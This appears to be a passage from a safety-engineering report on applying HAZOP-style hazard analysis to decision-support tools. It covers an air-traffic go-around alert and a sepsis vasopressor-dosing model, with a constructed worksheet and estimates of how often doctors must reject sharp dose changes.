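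Without a correct early alert, the two aircraft came within 2 nautical miles of each other at nearly the same height, although the rules require 3 miles or 300 metres of height between them. With a correct alert at four or six miles, they stayed more than 1,000 metres apart in height. False alerts never brought aircraft too close, but they caused the loss of a landing or a departure slot. At four miles, an alert saved the controller about 1.6 actions on average, after allowing for false alerts (2 × 0.87 − 1 × 0.13).

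The four-mile tactic can hide false alerts, a side effect the project does not discuss. When a controller responds to a false alert by ordering a go-around, the aircraft goes around, and on the screen the tool appears to have been right. Abate and Humm expect controllers' trust to come mainly from their own experience of the tool's accuracy, but at four miles they would see hardly any of its mistakes. An airport could correct for this by checking the flight data afterwards to see whether the approach had been stable.

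### Could the exercises have revealed overconfidence?

Abate and Humm considered the tool's unwanted effects "highly unlikely", including the possibility that a controller would treat a missing alert as a guarantee that the aircraft will land. They based this on what controllers told them. Five said that they would always prepare for an unannounced go-around. Two rated how likely the tool was to mislead them at 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The analysts added that controllers learn never to base a clearance on an assumption, and that training and written guidelines would cover the tool.

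Controllers know their job, and their training is a real safeguard. But asking them whether they rely too much on a machine is a weak test, because people rarely notice when they do. The project was also inconsistent. It tuned the tool so that controllers could treat an alert as almost certain, then classed it as misuse if they treated a prediction as certain. In the written comments, one of the two controllers was more cautious and expected to give non-standard instructions slightly more often with the tool, which could lead to misunderstandings.

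The simulation could not have shown whether the tool makes controllers overconfident. Beller and colleagues state that the controllers knew beforehand whether a go-around would occur, so nothing could surprise them. The researchers also never simulated a missed alert. They assumed that an unannounced go-around with the tool would be the same as one without it, which is true only if the tool has not made controllers less ready. The project report acknowledges this and leaves misuse of the tool as a landing predictor, along with loss of skill, to long-term studies.

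A proper test would need many unannounced go-arounds. If overconfidence spoiled the controller's response in one of every 50, researchers would have to watch about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With five controllers, each would have to handle 30, and by then any controller would be expecting the next one.

Experience would not correct the habit either, because a controller who read every blank screen as "this one will land" would be right more than 99.7% of the time. Abate and Humm note that predicting more of the go-arounds would increase both the tool's benefit and the temptation to read a blank screen this way.

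### Which deviations have turned up

| User deviation | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Accepts dangerous advice | Seen in 17% of unsafe cases at the simulated bedside, and much more often with mammograms |
| Rejects acceptable advice | Seen in 29% of safe cases |
| Moves partway towards bad advice | Seen in both sepsis experiments; harmful or helpful depending on how bad the advice is |
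| Gives in to a colleague who supports bad advice | Seen twice in 38 attempts |
| Overlooks a change on the screen | Seen with the runway-sequence assistant, but nobody published a count |
| Accepts a sharp change of dose (cause 9 in the sepsis analysis) | Partly tested; some unsafe doses were sharp increases, but doctors made only one decision per patient |
| Reads a missing alert as "all clear" | Not tested |
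| Checks less, or loses skill, over months | Not tested |

The first two rows confirm what analysts had predicted, so anyone writing a worksheet can now treat them as things that happen. The last two are different, because a doctor who meets two unsafe doses among six patients in under an hour has good reason to stay alert. A simulation that short cannot reproduce the experience of seeing the 300th sensible recommendation in a row.

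For SafeOPS, researchers could study the habit without planting any errors. Munich had about one go-around a day in the project's data, and the tool would miss most of them, so controllers would face nearly 300 a year without warning. Radar and radio recordings would show how long the controller took to give the first instruction after each one began. If that time grew in the months after the tool arrived, controllers would have become less ready, even if they said otherwise in a questionnaire. Hospitals have no such convenient measure, because a wrong dose of vasopressor is harder to detect than a go-around.

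## A worked example: the doctor's final decision as a node

In the experiments, doctors accepted some unsafe doses and rejected some safe ones. None of the published guideword worksheets has a row for each of these errors. The worksheet below does. It covers one step of the sepsis workflow, in which a doctor who has already chosen a vasopressor dose sees the model's dose and decides what to order. The worksheet is a constructed example that no clinical team has reviewed, though most of the causes it lists come from published work. Part of the method comes from robotics.

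### Guidewords for conditions and messages

HAZOP-UML, the method Guiochet used on the robot that helps patients stand up, combines HAZOP with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing systems. The team in an ordinary HAZOP has to decide which parameters to examine, but a HAZOP-UML analyst takes them from the diagrams, mainly from two kinds.

The first kind shows use cases, which are tasks that a person carries out with the machine, such as standing up. The analyst lists the conditions that must hold before, during and after the task, and applies six guidewords to each. One condition is that the robot's battery has enough charge. Under the guideword "no", nothing checks the charge, the robot starts with too little, and the patient may fall when it stops. "Other than" means that a false condition is treated as true, or a true one as false. In Guiochet's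 example, the battery has enough charge, but the robot registers it as low and does not start.

The second kind shows messages between a person and a machine, such as a button press, a spoken alarm or a push on the handles. The analyst applies guidewords to each message's order, timing, sender, receiver and content, and to any condition for sending it. "Part of", applied to content, means some of the information is missing.

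Both kinds suit a decision-support tool. The model's recommended dose is a message to the doctor, and the doctor's order is a message to the nurse. The doctor's decision comes between these messages and depends on conditions, such as the doctor knowing the current dose.

### Half a month's work per robot

Guiochet reports three case studies. The counts here combine use cases and messages.

| | Factory robot with an arm | Robot that helps patients stand | Factory robot that carries boxes |
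|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month. A colleague then revised the tables, and specialists checked the resulting hazards and recommendations. The analyst could do most of the work alone because specialists had already helped to check the diagrams. The analyst also kept a list of assumptions for the specialists to confirm. This took much less effort than the SMART pilot's eight workshops. For the first robot, about 23% of the deviations led to a recommendation, but for the third, only 3% did.

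A workshop using a simpler method had found six hazards for the robot that helps patients stand. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including frequent false alarms and the robot getting in the way of staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but the method's developers made the comparison themselves, and nobody knows which hazards both analyses missed.

"Other than" was the most productive guideword for conditions. For the first robot, it produced 95 of the 179 deviations that the analyst could interpret, while "late" produced three. Guiochet also points out that neither the diagrams nor the tables record the surroundings, such as poor light. On a ward, the equivalent would be a busy night, so the worksheet below lists such circumstances in the causes column.

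### Guidewords for human actions

Some errors have more to do with people than with messages. The Chemical Industries Association's *Raising Awareness of Human Factors* (2019) reproduces a list of guidewords for a "human HAZOP" from HSE, the British safety regulator. Most match the SHERPA errors described earlier, such as "check omitted" and "right operation on wrong object". The list also has guidewords for planning errors and for violations (deliberate departures from a procedure).

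"Violation" is useful here because a busy doctor has to enter two doses and a reason. *Managing Human Failures*, guidance from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, describes violations as usually well-meaning attempts to get the job done, often where the task is badly designed. The analyst should therefore ask what makes the shortcut attractive.

### A design intent that someone can check

Jia's table for this step states no design intent. A testable one could have five conditions, each of which leaves a trace:

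1. **Right patient.** The identity on the order matches the identity on the model's input data and on the pump.
2. **Current dose checked.** The doctor confirms the dose that the pump is delivering, from a reading no more than five minutes old.
3. **Both recommendations considered.** The doctor saves a first dose before the model's dose appears, and has both in view when making the final decision.
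4. **Decision in time.** The order reaches the nurse within 15 minutes of the model's recommendation.
5. **Reason recorded.** The doctor gives a reason for any sharp change of dose and for any large departure from the model's dose.

The time limits are placeholders that intensive-care staff would need to replace. The third condition is the weakest, because a log can record that both doses were on the screen but not that the doctor thought about them.

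The intent does not include the correct dose, which nobody can state for most patients, so a doctor could meet all five conditions and still choose badly. To count how often doctors accept bad advice or reject good advice, researchers would have to put prepared cases in a simulation and have other doctors label them beforehand. When Nagendran and colleagues piloted the cases for the bedside experiment, doctors agreed with 93% of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels even though the doses were deliberately extreme, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

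### The worksheet

The worksheet covers the size of the dose but not the choice of drug, which Jia includes in the table for this step, for instance when a doctor fails to check for allergies. Each mitigation starts with what it would change.

| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Mitigation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Doctor does not check the current dose | Screen shows only the recommended dose | Doctor orders a sharp change without realising it | Display: show the current dose, the doctor's first dose and the model's dose side by side | Share of doctors who can state the current dose just after deciding |
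| Other than | Doctor takes an unsafe dose for a safe one and accepts it | Automation bias, perhaps on a busy night after a long run of good advice | Blood pressure collapses or surges | Model: retrain it to recommend fewer sharp changes. Workflow: a colleague confirms any sharp change | Share of planted unsafe doses that doctors order, and how far they move towards the rest |
| Other than | Doctor takes a safe dose for an unsafe one and rejects it | Doctor lost trust after an earlier mistake by the model | Patient gets too little or too much, or a sharp change that the doctor had planned | Training: practise on cases in which the model's dose was better than most doctors' | Share of planted safe doses that doctors reject |
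| Other than | Order goes to the wrong patient | Two records open at once; confusion at handover | One patient gets an unneeded drug and another goes without | Display: name and bed number beside the dose. Workflow: nurse scans the patient's wristband | Orders that doctors cancel and re-enter for another patient within ten minutes |
| Part of | Order gives the new dose but not how fast to reach it | Tool asks for a dose, while doctors usually set a target | Nurse makes the whole change in one step | Workflow: order includes a blood-pressure target and a largest single step | Largest change in any ten minutes, from the pump's records |
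| As well as | Nurse receives the doctor's first dose as well as the final one | Software stores the first dose as an order | Nurse gives the first dose, then has to change it | Workflow: save the first dose as a note that cannot go to the ward | Number of first doses that reach a pump |
| Before | Doctor sees the model's dose before choosing one | Screen opens with the model's dose showing | First dose is no longer an independent check | Display: hide the model's dose until the doctor saves one | Share of cases in which the log shows the model's dose first |
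| Late | Doctor decides after the patient's condition has changed | Another emergency interrupts the doctor | Dose suits the patient's earlier condition | Display: show the age of the data and withdraw old recommendations | Time from recommendation to order |
| Violation | Doctor enters a token first dose or a stock reason | Too many steps for a busy shift | Records look complete but hide how the doctor decided | Workflow: ask for a reason only when the intent requires one | First doses entered within five seconds; share of reasons that a colleague can match to the notes |

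The first two "other than" rows come from the two halves of Guiochet's definition. The analyst rated a needless refusal as harmless for the robot's battery, but refusing a good dose can hurt the patient. Festor and colleagues point out that a tool meant to improve on current care will sometimes recommend doses that the team would not have chosen. A doctor who rejected every unfamiliar dose would also reject the improvements.

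The "part of" row depends on how intensive-care doctors usually prescribe vasopressors. According to Festor and colleagues, they seldom prescribe an hourly dose. They usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the drug within a reasonable range. A tool that prompts for a dose leaves less to the nurse's judgement, and the nurse may no longer be able to tell from the order what the doctor is trying to achieve.

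The "as well as" row exists only because the doctor chooses a dose twice. The system then contains two doses, and somebody could act on the first by mistake.

Jia's "late" row for this step lists late or missing inputs, but no causes involving the doctor. One obvious possibility is that the doctor is interrupted, which matters more for a drug that acts within minutes.

### Changing the model, the display, the workflow or the training

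HSE prefers to control human error by redesigning the task or the equipment. HPOG explains that training is often the wrong remedy because it cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in familiar work that people can do without concentrating. Training works better for mistakes, in which someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. It could therefore help a doctor who wrongly believes that the model is reliable for the very sickest patients, but a doctor who forgets to look at the current dose needs a better screen.

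Retraining the model reduces the number of sharp changes it recommends, so it helps even if the doctor notices nothing. But retraining appears in only one row, because no change to the model would stop a doctor from opening the wrong record.

The display can help with most of the checks, but it adds a dependency on the link to the pump. If that link fails, the screen may keep showing an old dose as the current one. The Chemical Industries Association warns that adding an alarm or an automatic trip shifts part of the safety task from operators to the people who inspect and maintain the equipment, and recommends a human HAZOP of their work too. Here, somebody would have to test the link regularly, and the screen should go blank when the reading is too old.

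Changes to the workflow take up staff time. With the modified sepsis model, about one test patient in 13 had a sharp change that would require a colleague's confirmation, compared with about one in three with the original model. At the original rate, staff would probably soon have been confirming without looking. Redesigning the model therefore also makes the second check more practical.

### How many sharp changes must doctors reject?

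The patient counts from the sepsis study allow a rough estimate of how good the doctor's check has to be. Let N be the number of test patients for whom the model recommends a sharp change, a the share of those changes that doctors accept, and d the number of patients to whom doctors give a sharp change on their own initiative. Then:

patients with a sharp change = N × a + d

Jia and colleagues counted 60 such patients under the doctors' historical practice. If d is zero, a can be at most 60/N without exceeding that count.

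| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a sharp recommendation (N) | 756 | 170 |
| Largest share doctors can accept | 8% | 35% |
| Share doctors must reject | 92% | 65% |
| Patients affected if doctors reject 83% | 129 | 29 |

The last row uses the rate at which doctors stopped unsafe doses at the simulated bedside. Doctors who matched that rate here would be good enough for the modified model but not for the original one.

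The required rates also affect how much evidence a safety case would need. According to the Chemical Industries Association, HSE does not accept a generic human error figure below 10% for major chemical sites unless the analyst has adapted it to local circumstances. The rule does not cover hospitals, but it is sensible to borrow. With the original model, doctors would have to fail no more than 8% of the time, so a generic figure would not be enough under this rule. The modified model allows a failure rate of up to 35%.

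The calculation makes several simplifications, and most of them flatter the doctor's check. The largest is that it counts patients, while doctors make decisions. A patient may get several sharp recommendations, and accepting any one of them is enough to put that patient in the count. If doctors reject each recommendation independently with probability r, a patient with k of them escapes with probability rᵏ. The required rates then rise:

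| Sharp recommendations per affected patient | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 65% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |

At three per patient, the 83% from the simulation would no longer be enough even for the modified model.

Setting d to zero also understates the share of sharp changes that doctors would have to reject. If they gave sharp changes to 30 other patients on their own initiative, they would have to reject 82% of the modified model's sharp changes and 96% of the original's.

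The calculation also assumes that doctors are equally likely to accept the change for every patient, although a sharp rise probably looks more reasonable for a very sick one. Suppose 50 of the 170 patients are very sick, and doctors accept the change for 80% of them but for only 10% of the other 120. Doctors then accept 52 changes, which is within the limit, but 40 of those are for the patients least able to tolerate a mistake.

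A doctor who moves halfway from no vasopressor to the top level gives 0.39 mcg/kg/min. The calculation counts this as a rejection because the change is below the 0.75 threshold. It also treats every sharp change as undesirable, although some of the 60 historical patients may have needed one.

The effects of redesign and checking multiply. Retraining cut the number of patients with sharp recommendations by a factor of 4.4, so at any fixed acceptance rate it cuts the number harmed by the same factor. The acceptance rate may rise once bad recommendations are rare. But if doctors accepted 17% of the original model's sharp changes, they would have to accept more than 76% of the modified model's for the redesign to leave patients worse off. The number of accepted sharp changes would already exceed the historical 60 at an acceptance rate of 35%.

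A hospital could replace these figures with its own. Jia and colleagues mention running a model in "silent mode", in which nobody uses its recommendations, and this would give a local value for N before any patient was at risk. The hospital would have to measure the acceptance rate on the ward. A unit that treats 500 sepsis patients a year would see about 39 with a sharp recommendation from the modified model, so it might need most of a year to tell an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 40%.
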